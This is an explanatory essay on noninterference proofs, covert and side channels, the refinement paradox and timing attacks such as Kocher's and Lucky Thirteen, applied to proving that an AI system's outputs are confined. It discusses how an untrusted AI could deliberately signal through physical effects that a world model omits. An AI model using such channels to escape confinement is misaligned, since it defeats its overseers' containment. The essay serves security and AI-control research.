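# Physical side channels and the limits of noninterference proofs, from processors to AI world models

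## Confinement, noninterference and the parts of a guaranteed-safe AI system

A computing system has noninterference if changing a protected input never changes what a chosen observer can see. To prove this mathematically, researchers model the system, specify the protected input and what the observer sees, and show that the property holds in every run the model allows. Testing gives a weaker guarantee because it covers only some runs.

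A noninterference proof applies to a model, which leaves out some of the physical machine's behavior. A computer running a program takes time, draws current, warms up and gives off radio waves. A model of the program usually has no variable for any of these effects, and attackers have used them to extract secrets.

The gap now matters for AI as well. Some researchers want to prove that an AI system's output can affect only certain things in the world. Even if they succeed, the output may not be confined if the model behind the proof leaves out heat, time or radio emission. Computer security researchers have studied this problem the longest, starting with how to confine an untrusted program.

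### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong answers the customer can use as evidence for a claim, or by passing the data to its owner, which usually leaves no trace. Confining the service means running it so that it can send information only to the customer who called it. Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, even though some might stop working under confinement.

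Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the service writing the data to a file that its owner reads later, or sending the owner's program a message. Less obviously, the service can encode a few bits in the amount of its bill, which the owner has to see. It can also use file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the service can open and close a file while the owner's program keeps trying to open it for writing. Each refusal or success carries one bit. With three such files, one for the data and two as clocks to synchronize the programs, the service can send a steady stream of bits.

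The last leak on the list needs no shared file. The service can vary how heavily it computes, which changes how fast the whole machine runs, and another program can measure the slowdown. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that information theory provides encodings that send a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Shrinking the effect therefore lowers the data rate without closing the channel.

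Lampson sorted these paths into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* run through anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as files and their locks.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to have, such as the bill.
- *Covert channels* run through things that nobody meant to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

Forbidding the service to call any other program would reliably confine it, but this is impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative is to trust the operating system to block every channel. Lampson's rule was that the customer decides in advance what the service may feed into the bill and the system load, and the operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Someone still has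 to list the channels first, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow a system unreasonably. To stop programs from signalling through timing, the system could give each one a virtual clock that advances only with that program's own activity. Lipner was unsure that this would work, because users can also tell time outside the system, for example with a wristwatch.

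### Two runs that differ in one input

Lampson's method starts from the paths, whereas *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) starts from a statement of who must not affect whom. In their system, users issue commands and see outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

The check compares two runs from the same starting point. One run executes a sequence of commands from all the users, and the other executes the same sequence with the first group's commands removed. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every possible sequence, the second group sees the same thing at the end of both runs. Later work often changes the protected input instead of deleting it, for example by using a different secret key in each run, but still compares what the second group sees.

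One run is not enough to determine whether a system leaks a secret. A screen that shows the number 42 leaks information about the secret only if it would have shown something else had the secret been different.

The definition does not specify what the protected input is, so it serves two purposes that sound very different. The first is secrecy. In a military system with clearance levels, the protected input is whatever the highly cleared users do, and the observers are everyone below them. If the observers see the same thing regardless of what those users do, nothing secret has reached them. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) describes this in terms of an attacker, whose possible observations are independent of the secrets.

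The other purpose is integrity, or keeping an untrusted party's influence out. In Goguen and Meseguer's first example, the protected input is all the commands that create, change or delete a certain file, and the observer is a user who reads it. Noninterference then means that no such command can alter what the user reads. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, also describes noninterference in terms of influence, saying that no action by one domain can influence the outputs later visible to another domain. If noninterference holds in both directions, the group is isolated, and nothing flows in or out.

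A claim that an AI's output has confined effects takes the integrity form of noninterference. The AI's output is the input that varies, and the observer is every part of the world that the output must not affect.

Whether noninterference rules out a channel depends on what the model counts as seeing. Goguen and Meseguer's model has a function that lists what each user sees in each state of the system, and they assume that it contains all the information the system gives to users. They note in a parenthesis that users presumably learn things "in other ways outside the system", but don't describe them. Measuring the slowdown, as Lampson's program does, is one of those outside ways unless the function includes the slowdown. The definition allows the function to include time, in which case noninterference covers time too.

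So the omission is a choice the modeller makes before the proof begins. Goguen and Meseguer set out four stages: find out what security a community needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

### One division, from source code to physics

Nobody can reason about a whole computer at once, so modellers work at an abstraction level, a description that keeps some facts and omits the rest. A single division operation shows what each level omits.

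The top level is source code, where a programmer writes that the quotient is *a* divided by *b*, and the division is only arithmetic.

A compiler turns the line into a machine instruction that divides the value in one register by the value in another and puts the result in a third. Registers are small storage slots inside a processor. The instruction set architecture, or ISA, describes what such instructions compute. Hardware makers build processors to implement it, and software makers write programs that rely on it. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) notes that proofs of compiler correctness connect a source program to its translation at this level. The ISA describes execution one instruction at a time, but it does not specify how long each instruction takes.

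The microarchitecture is the level below the ISA. It carries out the instructions, and its time is measured in clock cycles. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) uses a toy processor in which every division takes 32 cycles, except division by 0 or 1, which takes one.

Now let *a* be zero and let *b* be a secret number other than zero. The quotient is always zero, so a program that outputs only the quotient gives the same output for every secret, and the noninterference proof at ISA level is easy and correct. An observer who can count cycles can still tell a secret of 1 from a secret of 7, because dividing by 7 takes 31 cycles longer. The processor is not faulty, since it computes what the ISA requires in both cases, and Reineke stresses that the ISA abstracts from timing details by design.

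Suppose the chip's designers remove the shortcut, so that every division takes 32 cycles and the cycle count no longer depends on the secret. The divider is still a circuit of transistors that switch between voltages, and which of them switch depends on the numbers involved. In binary, 7 is 111 and 1 is 001, so the two divisions can draw slightly different currents even though they take the same number of cycles. A changing current produces an electromagnetic field and some heat, and it can make components vibrate. A description of the chip as ones and zeros at clock ticks leaves out all of these physical effects.

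Proofs have been moving down this stack. *Granite* (2026), a method for verifying processors, assumes an observer who reads the processor's digital output signals at every clock cycle, so its proofs cover the 31-cycle difference. The method excludes power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues for extending proofs from source code through compiled programs and the ISA to the hardware design, because an attacker can still operate in any layer below the verified one.

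The call also makes a larger claim, that the surface open to cyberattack is bounded and can in principle be fully characterised. This claim covers only attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. A footnote acknowledges that physical side channels are real and consequential, but leaves them to other defences. That restriction is sensible when the attacker is at the far end of a network, but the surface is bounded partly because the definition excludes physical side channels.

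### Side channels and covert channels

The division can leak in two situations. In the first, a programmer who never thought about timing writes a program that divides by a secret key, and an eavesdropper who times the division learns something about the key. This is a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect through which a system reveals data. In the second, someone plants a program that has access to the secret and divides by 1 to send a one and by 7 to send a zero. This is a covert channel, which uses the same kind of path but has a deliberate sender.

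(Usage has shifted since 1973. Lampson kept the word "covert" for effects like system load, whereas security engineers now also call the hidden use of storage a covert channel.)

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly. The sender is often a Trojan horse, an untrusted program that a malicious user has got into the system. Covert channels can use the same physical paths that produce accidental leaks. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides on Lampson's paper, lists power consumption among the covert channels, along with system load and locks.

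An honest program's author can defend against a side channel by rewriting the program so that the secret never reaches the divider. A covert sender's author is the adversary and won't make that change. The sender can also repeat itself, choose the quietest moment and use the encodings Lampson had in mind, so it can exploit effects that would be too faint to matter as accidental leaks. An AI system whose output nobody is ready to trust must be treated as a possible sender. A confinement claim about it must therefore cover both the effects its output happens to have and those the system could choose its output to produce.

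### Where a confinement claim fits in guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of approaches with three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and predicts what would happen as a result of a given output. The *safety specification* states, in the world model's vocabulary, which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate that others can check, showing that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or a bound on the probability of harm. Without a world model, a verifier can relate the AI's inputs to its outputs but cannot determine the effects of those outputs.

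ARIA runs a £59 million programme on these lines, also called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, composed with a world model, satisfies its specification. When the programme began in 2024, it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Nora Ammann writes in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on this has become less likely and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme now builds tools for AI agents to produce verified software and hardware, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's overview page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, announces £22 million for eight projects, whose targets include containing AI agents. Containing an agent is close to Lampson's problem, with the agent as the service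 and its user as the customer.

In the three-part scheme, a confinement claim would be a safety specification. It would be a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs that can require comparing two or more of them. Dalrymple and colleagues expressly allow such specifications. If an AI is allowed only to answer questions on one reader's screen, the specification would require everything in the world model except that screen to be the same whichever answer the AI gives, at least until the reader acts on the answer. The world model would supply a run for each of two answers, and the verifier would show that the runs match outside the screen up to that point.

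The observer in this claim is a list of world-model variables. If the model has no variable for the radio field around the server, no specification written over that model can include the field, so even a valid certificate doesn't show whether the field changes with the answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate them, which means allowing at least everything that could really happen. They also say that a world model need not be complete, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the AI is used. For a specification about a particular harm, such as a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, an incomplete model can still cover every relevant effect, because most of physics has no bearing on the harm. A confinement specification concerns everything outside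 the permitted channel, so it is much harder to say which physical effects are irrelevant.

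## What a noninterference theorem proves and why refinement can break it

Goguen and Meseguer's definition applies to an abstract machine with a set of states, a starting state and a set of actions. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) describes such a machine with two functions. One gives the next state after an action, and the other gives the output returned to whoever performed it. Each action belongs to a party, and a policy lists which parties may influence which others.

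### A machine with one secret bit

A machine small enough to check by hand has a secret bit *h* and a public bit *p*, both 0 at the start. Its state is the pair (*h*, *p*), so it has four states. A cleared user can set *h* with the actions *set0* and *set1*. The observer can reverse *p* with *flip* and get its value with *read*.

Checking noninterference means comparing what *read* returns with and without the cleared user's actions. After the sequence *set1, flip, set0, flip, flip*, the public bit is 1. Removing the cleared user's actions leaves three flips, and the public bit still ends at 1. This checks only one sequence, and sequences can be any length, so nobody can check them all one by one.

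Grouping the states that look the same to the observer avoids this problem. Here (0,0) and (1,0) form one group because *p* is 0 in both, and (0,1) and (1,1) form the other. Mathematicians call such a grouping an equivalence relation. Noninterference then means that any two runs that start in the same group and contain the same observer actions must end in the same group, whatever cleared-user actions are mixed in. This version also covers a secret that was in the machine before anyone used it.

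Three conditions on single steps are enough to prove the statement for sequences of every length. They are called unwinding conditions, and each one catches a different fault in the machine:

- *Output consistency*: in two states that look the same, each of the observer's actions returns the same output. The machine passes because *read* returns *p*. It would fail if *read* returned *h*.
- *Step consistency*: if two states look the same, they still look the same after the same action in both. The machine passes because *flip* reverses *p* whatever *h* is. It would fail if *flip* worked only when *h* is 1, because (0,0) would stay put while (1,0) became (1,1).
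- *Local respect*: an action by the cleared user leaves the machine in a state that looks the same to the observer as before. The machine passes because *set0* and *set1* change only *h*. It would fail if *set1* also set *p* to 1.

For this machine, the conditions require 20 checks. Step consistency needs eight, for four actions on two pairs of distinct look-alike states. Local respect needs eight, for two cleared-user actions in four states. Output consistency needs four, for two observer actions on the two pairs.

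Rushby proves that the conditions suffice by induction on the length of the sequence. Two runs start in look-alike states, one with the full sequence and one without the cleared user's actions. When the next action is the observer's, both runs perform it, and step consistency keeps their states looking alike. When it is the cleared user's, only the full run performs it, and local respect keeps that run's state in the same group. The two states therefore look alike after every action, and by output consistency they give the observer the same outputs. Rushby also proves the converse for policies built from clearance levels. Under such a policy, every secure machine satisfies the conditions for some grouping of states, so if the checks fail, either the machine leaks or the prover chose the wrong grouping.

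The faulty *flip* shows why local respect is not enough by itself. The cleared user's actions still change nothing the observer can see, but they leave a difference in *h* that the observer's own *flip* later carries into *p*. An AI's answer could have a similar delayed effect if it sat unnoticed in a log file until a routine backup copied it elsewhere. Step consistency rules out such a path, provided the formal model includes the log and the backup.

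Many real policies permit influence only along particular routes. Rushby's example is an encryption controller that receives plain messages on one side and sends encrypted ones out on the other. The plain side has to influence the network side, but only through the encryption unit or a bypass for the message headers. The definition of noninterference must therefore take later actions into account, because an early action on the plain side may influence the network side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. An AI that may affect the world only through a reader who chooses to act on its answer needs the same kind of policy.

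This was hard to formalise. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, as they later recognised. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition but argues that their unwinding theorem is wrong, and he checked the replacement by computer. People can therefore get the definition or the theorem wrong even before physics is considered, and machine-checked proofs help with the theorem.

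### What the theorem is relative to

The theorem depends on the small machine's states, transitions and observation function. If the real device has a third bit that the model omits, the proof does not cover what happens to that bit. If a voltage glitch can change *p* without any of the four actions, the device can make a transition that the model lacks.

The observation function matters most, because a weak choice makes the theorem easier to prove. Suppose the modeller puts all four states into one group, treating them as indistinguishable to the observer. Step consistency and local respect then hold automatically, as they would for any machine grouped this way, because no action can leave the group. Only output consistency can still fail, and only for outputs the modeller has listed.

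*Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, drops the output function and states noninterference directly in terms of the grouping. Its grouping records which parts of the state a party can read, plus anything else the kernel, the core of the operating system, might legitimately reveal to that party. Dropping the output function simplifies the theorem but removes the separate check that the grouping is fine enough, so a reader has to inspect the grouping as carefully as the proof. Leaving the processor's electrical current out of the grouping has the same effect, for that variable, as putting all states into one group.

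### A choice left open

So far each action has led to exactly one next state, but specifications are often looser. A designer may let whoever builds the system decide how long an operation takes, or which of two waiting programs runs first. Such a specification is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several behaviours from the same starting state.

Builders justify their choices by refinement. A more detailed system refines a specification if the specification allows all of the system's behaviours. Refinement saves a great deal of work, because anything true of every run the specification allows is also true of every run of the system. For example, if no allowed run divides by zero, no run of the system does either.

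Noninterference does not always carry over in this way. Suppose a specification allows an operation on a secret bit *h* to take either 1 or 2 clock ticks, whatever the value of *h*. An engineer then builds a circuit that takes 1 + *h* ticks.

| Secret bit *h* | Delays the specification allows | Delay of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |

The specification allows every run of the circuit, so the circuit is a correct refinement. Under the specification, a delay of 1 is possible with either secret, so an observer who sees it cannot rule out either value. With the circuit, the delay is 1 when *h* is 0 and 2 when *h* is 1, so the observer can work out *h* from the delay. If both values were equally likely beforehand, the observer learns one bit. Over 128 such operations, each on a different bit of a 128-bit key, the observer learns the whole key.

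Whether the specification originally satisfied noninterference depends on which reading of the definition is used. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) gives two readings of Goguen and Meseguer's condition. The strict reading requires any two runs that differ only in the protected input to look the same to the observer. The lenient reading requires only that, for every run, some run with the protected input removed or changed looks the same to the observer. The readings agree when each sequence of actions produces exactly one run, as Goguen and Meseguer assumed, but can differ when the specification allows more than one.

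The delay specification fails the strict definition because it allows a run with *h* = 0 and delay 1 and another with *h* = 1 and delay 2. It passes the lenient one because it allows a run for every combination of delay and secret. Researchers call lenient definitions *possibilistic* because they concern only which observations are possible with which secrets. The circuit breaks the lenient property by removing the matching runs.

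Possibilistic definitions have another weakness, which appears even if no run disappears. Suppose the circuit takes 1 + *h* ticks 99% of the time and the other allowed delay 1% of the time. Both delays are still possible with either secret, so the possibilistic property holds. But if the two secrets are equally likely, a single timing gives the observer about 0.92 bits of information about the secret on average. A specification that allows two delays does not determine how often each occurs or whether the choice depends on the secret.

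### From Jacob's paradox to determinism

Computer scientists call this failure the *refinement paradox* and usually trace it to Jeremy Jacob's 1989 paper *On the Derivation of Secure Components*. It seemed paradoxical because refinement was supposed to preserve whatever a designer had proved. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991) took the problem as known and proposed a way of writing specifications, together with a restricted kind of refinement that preserves their security.

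McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving Functions* gives the extreme example of a specification that allows every possible run. It satisfies the possibilistic property trivially, because any public behaviour can occur with any secret behaviour. Yet one of its refinements copies each secret input to a public output one step later.

McLean uses the example to show that the possibilistic property cannot be a property of single runs, because every property of single runs survives when runs are removed. The possibilistic property depends on what else the system could have done, which cannot be determined from a single run. McLean gives a sufficient condition for a refinement to keep the property: whenever it removes a run that served as the match for two remaining runs, another remaining run can take its place. A circuit that always takes 1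 tick meets this condition, but the 1 + *h* circuit does not.

Connecting components can break noninterference, just as refining them can. When two systems feed their outputs into each other, the combined system keeps only the runs that are consistent on both sides, and the runs it loses may include the matching ones that noninterference requires. McLean analyses a case in which two components each have a zero-capacity channel from secret to public, but the combined system has a channel that carries information.

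A. W. Roscoe concluded that the lenient definitions were wrong from the start. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes his remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to call a process secure when it is allowed to behave insecurely. Roscoe and colleagues instead required the observer's view to be deterministic once the secret activity has been abstracted away. They worked in CSP, a mathematical language for processes that communicate through events. In its standard model, a deterministic process is one that cannot be refined any further, so if the observer's view is deterministic, the specification leaves no choice that a builder could tie to the secret.

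*Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) still treats the paradox as an old and difficult problem, and solves it with a method due to Carroll Morgan. The method pairs the secret with a "shadow", the set of values the secret could have as far as the observer can tell. A refinement may remove other choices, but it may not shrink this set. In the delay example, a delay of 1 leaves the set {0, 1} under the specification but {0} under the circuit, so the circuit is not a valid refinement under Morgan's rule.

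### Which forms survive refinement

Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) gives a general account of which security properties refinement preserves. It treats a system as the set of all its runs. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *systems*.

Refinement removes runs, so it preserves a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of an acceptable system's runs is also acceptable. Clarkson and Schneider call such hyperproperties subset-closed. All ordinary properties are subset-closed, and so are some hyperproperties that compare runs.

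The most important of these for confidentiality is *observational determinism*, which requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to the observer go on looking the same. Removing runs cannot break it, because if every such pair in the larger set matches, so does every such pair in the smaller one. The delay specification fails observational determinism before anyone builds a circuit. To satisfy the property, a designer has to specify a constant delay or make the delay depend only on public information.

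*Generalised noninterference* is a possibilistic property. It requires that, for any two runs, the system also has a run that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the observer sees in the other. If one run has *h* = 0 and delay 1, and another has *h* = 1 and delay 2, there must also be a run with *h* = 0 and delay 2. The specification allows that run, but the circuit never produces it.

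The difference also affects testing. Two finite runs can refute observational determinism if they start out looking the same and then visibly diverge. No finite set of test runs can refute a possibilistic property, because the matching run it requires might still turn up. A tester who times the 1 + *h* circuit a million times has strong statistical evidence of a leak but hasn't logically refuted generalised noninterference.

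Proving observational determinism is easier for a similar reason. The prover can combine two copies of the system, start them with equal public values, and show that those values stay equal. This technique, called self-composition, turns a claim about pairs of runs into a claim about single runs of the combined system, which existing tools can check. Lamport and Schneider extend self-composition to many possibilistic properties, but the prover must then also construct the matching run.

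### What the surviving forms cost

Observational determinism rules out visible randomness even when it is harmless. A program that prints the result of a fair coin toss violates the property, although the toss reveals nothing about any secret. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which program runs next. Its decisions can reasonably vary if secrets cannot influence them, but observational determinism forbids variation that the observer can see. They also point out that modellers leave a choice open when they do not know its probabilities, and the property would exclude those models too.

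Murray and colleagues accepted this trade-off deliberately. Their unwinding conditions work for nondeterministic systems and survive refinement, which let them reason about an abstract description of the seL4 operating-system kernel instead of its much longer code. They also proved that noninterference can survive refinement only if no action can lead from a given state to two states that some party can tell apart. A visible choice between two such states might stand for a secret that the description omits, and some refinement would then reveal it. Anyone working with a description that allows such choices has to make it more concrete before proving anything about confidentiality.

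Several researchers have tried to define determinism so that it excludes leaks without excluding ordinary programs. In *Scheduler-Specific Confidentiality for Multi-Threaded Programs and Its Logic-Based Verification*, Huisman and Ngo found shortcomings in all the existing definitions for programs with several threads (parts that run concurrently), since some accept insecure programs and others reject too many harmless ones. In *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP*, Roscoe and Huang (2012) show that many timed processes have no deterministic refinement, so Roscoe's earlier test does not work for them. They replace "deterministic" with "maximally refined", meaning that no further refinement is possible.

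*Granite* uses a less restrictive rule for processors. Its specifications can leave open when the processor responds to an interrupt, a signal to pause and handle something else. Ordinary refinement would allow a chip that responds immediately only when a secret bit is 1. *Granite* therefore requires a function that makes each such choice from public information alone. The prover may supply any such function, so different designs can pass. In the delay example, the rule accepts circuits that always take 1 tick, always take 2, or alternate between them. It rejects 1 + *h*, because no function of public information gives that delay for both values of *h*.

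This seems the best compromise for hardware because it explicitly requires that the secret play no part in the choice, a condition the possibilistic definitions leave out. Someone must still classify every input as public or secret.

### A variable the model never had

A footnote in McLean's paper distinguishes the refinement paradox from another problem. In the refinement paradox, removing possible outputs can make a channel that carried no information start to carry some, as in the 1 + *h* circuit. The other problem is that lower-level details can introduce channels that did not exist in the specification.

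If the circuit always takes 2 ticks instead, its delay no longer depends on *h*, so it has observational determinism for an observer who sees the delay. But if it draws 5 milliamps when *h* is 0 and 6 when *h* is 1, an observer with a suitable meter learns *h*. The specification has no variable for current, so the circuit is still a correct refinement, and the theorem about delay is still true.

Repeating the proof on the finished circuit would expose the 1 + *h* delay, because the theorem's observer sees time and the circuit's two runs take different amounts of it. The proof would still miss the leak through the current, because the two runs match in every variable the observer sees. That leak would appear only if someone added the current to both the model and the observer's view.

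Subset-closed properties do not help when the lower level has extra variables, because the subset relation compares runs written in the same variables. The prover then needs a function that translates each detailed run into an abstract one. In Lamport and Schneider's example of a screen, the specification describes characters, the implementation describes pixels, and the function maps each pattern of pixels to the characters it displays. If a property compares runs only in the strict way, the detailed system inherits it, but only for the translated runs. Two patterns of pixels can both display the letter A while differing in shade, so a program could hide a secret in the shades and the inherited theorem would still be true.

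Lamport and Schneider use generalised noninterference to explain that, for a theorem of this kind to be useful, the secret and public parts of the state must together determine the value of every variable. This may hold at the level of characters, where each variable belongs to one part or the other. At the level of pixels, the shades belong to neither part unless somebody assigns them. To apply this criterion to any noninterference proof, one can list the variables of the more detailed system and look for those that the definitions of "secret" and "public" leave unassigned.

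A definition can appear to cover timing and still miss it. One widely used version of observational determinism, by Zdancewic and Myers, compares the sequences of states in two runs but ignores how often each state repeats. If the model represents waiting as a repeated state, waits of one tick and two ticks count as identical, so the 1 + *h* circuit passes. To expose the delay, the modeller has to add a clock reading to the observable state. The same version also lets a program leak information through whether it ever finishes.

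A modeller can settle on one level of detail for most specifications, but Roscoe and Huang argue that this is rarely possible for noninterference, because one can always imagine a more discerning spy. Adding time to the model covers an observer with a clock, but covering an observer with an antenna requires another variable and another proof.

A modeller who suspects that a variable is missing can add it without knowing how it behaves. In the 2-tick circuit, the modeller can give each state a current reading that may take any value at each step. The enlarged model is a sound overapproximation, since it allows whatever current the real circuit draws. But observational determinism fails for an observer who can see the current, because two runs that look the same at the start may then draw different amounts. Generalised noninterference holds for the enlarged model, but this does not show that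 the real circuit is secure, since its current may depend on *h*.

A useful proof requires establishing what the current depends on, by measurement or from the physics of the circuit, and restricting the model to those dependencies. A confinement proof based on a world model that overapproximates an AI's physical effects requires the same kind of evidence.

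## Timing attacks on programs that were proven or written to be secure

A model can leave out time, which is among the easiest variables for an attacker to measure. The attacker needs only a clock and can sometimes take the measurement over a network.

Suppose a program compares a guess with a stored 16-byte password one byte at a time and stops at the first byte that differs. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256<sup>16</sup> possible passwords, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. An attacker who sees only acceptance or rejection has to try them one by one. If the attacker can also measure response times, they can find each byte separately. A guess with the right first byte is rejected slightly later than the others, because the program goes on to compare the second byte. The attacker keeps that byte and moves on to the next, so finding the whole password takes at most 16 × 256 =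 4,096 guesses. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early timing attack that recovered passwords on the TENEX operating system.

The answer has to depend on the password, so strict noninterference is impossible here. Someone could still prove that each answer reveals only whether the guess is right. The proof would be correct for an observer who sees only the answers, but anyone who also times them learns how many leading bytes are right.

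### Kocher's attack on secret exponents

Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), recovered whole cryptographic keys from timings. RSA is a method for encrypting and signing messages, and Diffie-Hellman lets two parties agree on a shared key. Both raise a known number *y* to a secret power *x* and keep the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*. Their security assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, so that the known numbers do not reveal *x*, but this assumption does not cover how long the computation takes.

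A simple program for raising *y* to a secret power *x* works through the bits of *x* in order. At each bit it squares a running value, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by *y*. The total time depends on the numbers being multiplied as well as on how many bits are 1, so it can reveal more than that count. An attacker who knows *y* and has found the first few bits of *x* can compute the running value up to that point and predict how long the next multiplication would take, and can repeat this for many values of *y*.

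The attacker guesses the next bit and subtracts the predicted times from the measured totals. If the guess is right, the remainders vary less than before, because the subtraction removes a real source of variation. If it is wrong, the subtraction adds unrelated variation. After a wrong guess, later guesses stop reducing the variation, so the attacker can detect the mistake.

Kocher calculated how often this comparison picks the right guess. With *j* timings and *m* steps still unknown, the probability is about Φ(√(*j*/(2*m*))), where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to that value. For 250 timings and 126 remaining steps, this gives 0.84. In a test that timed a Diffie-Hellman-style exponentiation on a 120 MHz Pentium, the comparison picked the right guess in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5%. The attacks on faster versions of RSA were still theoretical in 1996.

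Adding random delays doesn't help much, because the number of timings an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system with 1,000 timings that vary by 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay that varies by a second raises the number to about 10 million, which is inconvenient for the attacker but far short of normal cryptographic security.

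Kocher preferred *blinding*, in which the program multiplies *y* by a secret random number before the exponentiation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the program is multiplying and cannot predict how long each multiplication will take. Kocher noted that blinding does not prove a program secure, since a maliciously designed routine could still have a timing pattern that reveals the exponent.

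The obvious remedy is to make every operation take the same time, but this is difficult in software. Kocher's reasons included compiler optimisations, cache hits and instruction timings, and later attacks exploited all three.

### Lucky Thirteen and a condition in a proof

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, had a security proof. *Lucky Thirteen* (AlFardan and Paterson, 2013) describes an attack on a mode of TLS in which the sender attaches a short tag that depends on the message and a secret key, adds padding to fill the last block, and encrypts everything. The receiver decrypts the message, removes the padding and checks the tag, which should expose any tampering.

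Earlier attacks had shown that anyone who can learn whether the padding was valid can decrypt messages. Paterson and other colleagues later proved, on paper, that this mode protects both the secrecy and the integrity of messages. One condition of the proof is that decryption must not reveal why a message failed.

The TLS standards instructed implementers to meet this condition by checking a tag even when the padding was wrong, treating the message as if it had no padding. The standards noted that this left a small timing difference but described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

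The timing difference arises because the tag's hash function processes data in 64-byte chunks. Inputs of up to 55 bytes need four hashing steps, and inputs of 56 to 119 bytes need five. AlFardan and Paterson altered encrypted messages so that valid padding of at least two bytes left no more than 55 bytes to hash, while any other ending left 56 or 57. Thirteen of the hashed bytes are header data, which is why the attack is called Lucky Thirteen. The extra step delays the receiver's error message by less than a microsecond.

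Each altered message ends the TLS session, so the attack needs a target that sends the same text in many sessions, such as a program that reconnects and resends a password. From the same local network, the researchers needed about 8 million sessions to recover one 16-byte block reliably. They estimated that a malicious script in the victim's browser would reduce this to about 8,000 sessions for each byte of a login cookie. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to this attack, a variant of it, or an older attack.

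The theorem remains true because it applies only to implementations that hide the cause of a failure. These implementations did not meet that condition, since their timing revealed the cause. The standards' writers underestimated the leak, and AlFardan and Paterson report that another team had found essentially the same channel but dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

### The constant-time rule

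Many cryptographic programmers now avoid such timing differences by writing constant-time code. In this code, secrets do not affect branches, memory addresses or any input that changes how long an instruction takes. A constant-time password check would compare all 16 bytes, combine the differences and test the result once at the end.

*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) describes the constant-time rule as a restriction on how data flows through a program. Despite its name, the rule does not refer to measured time. The paper's definition uses a *leakage trace*, which records every memory address the program reads or writes and the outcome of every conditional jump, but not the values stored at those addresses. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs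 produce identical traces. This is noninterference for an observer who sees the trace as well as the ordinary output. To cover variable-time instructions, the trace must also include the operands that affect their timing.

Programmers often satisfy the rule by replacing branches with arithmetic. To choose between *a* and *b* according to a secret bit *s*, a program can compute *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*. This works only if multiplication takes a fixed time, which it doesn't on some processors. Reineke gives the example of a shortcut for multiplying by zero.

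The rule has to hold even in the basic arithmetic. Genkin, Valenta and Yarom, in *May the Fourth Be With You* (2017), attacked the Libgcrypt library's implementation of Curve25519, a widely used key-agreement method. Its programmers had made the main calculation branchless and used a constant-time swap, but the arithmetic routines it called were not constant-time.

### Compilers that undo it

A compiler has to preserve what a program computes, but it doesn't have to preserve the leakage trace. If the compiler detects that *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b* selects one of two values, it may replace the arithmetic with a branch on *s*. The output is still correct for every input, but the program is no longer constant-time.

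In *When Constant-time Source Yields Variable-time Binary*, Kaufmann, Pelletier and colleagues (2016) found such a leak in curve25519-donna, another implementation of Curve25519. When they built it with Microsoft's 2015 compiler, it used a Windows library routine that contained a conditional branch. They recovered the complete private key from the timing differences, and the attack also works remotely. The programmer had not written the library, and a review of the source code would not have covered it.

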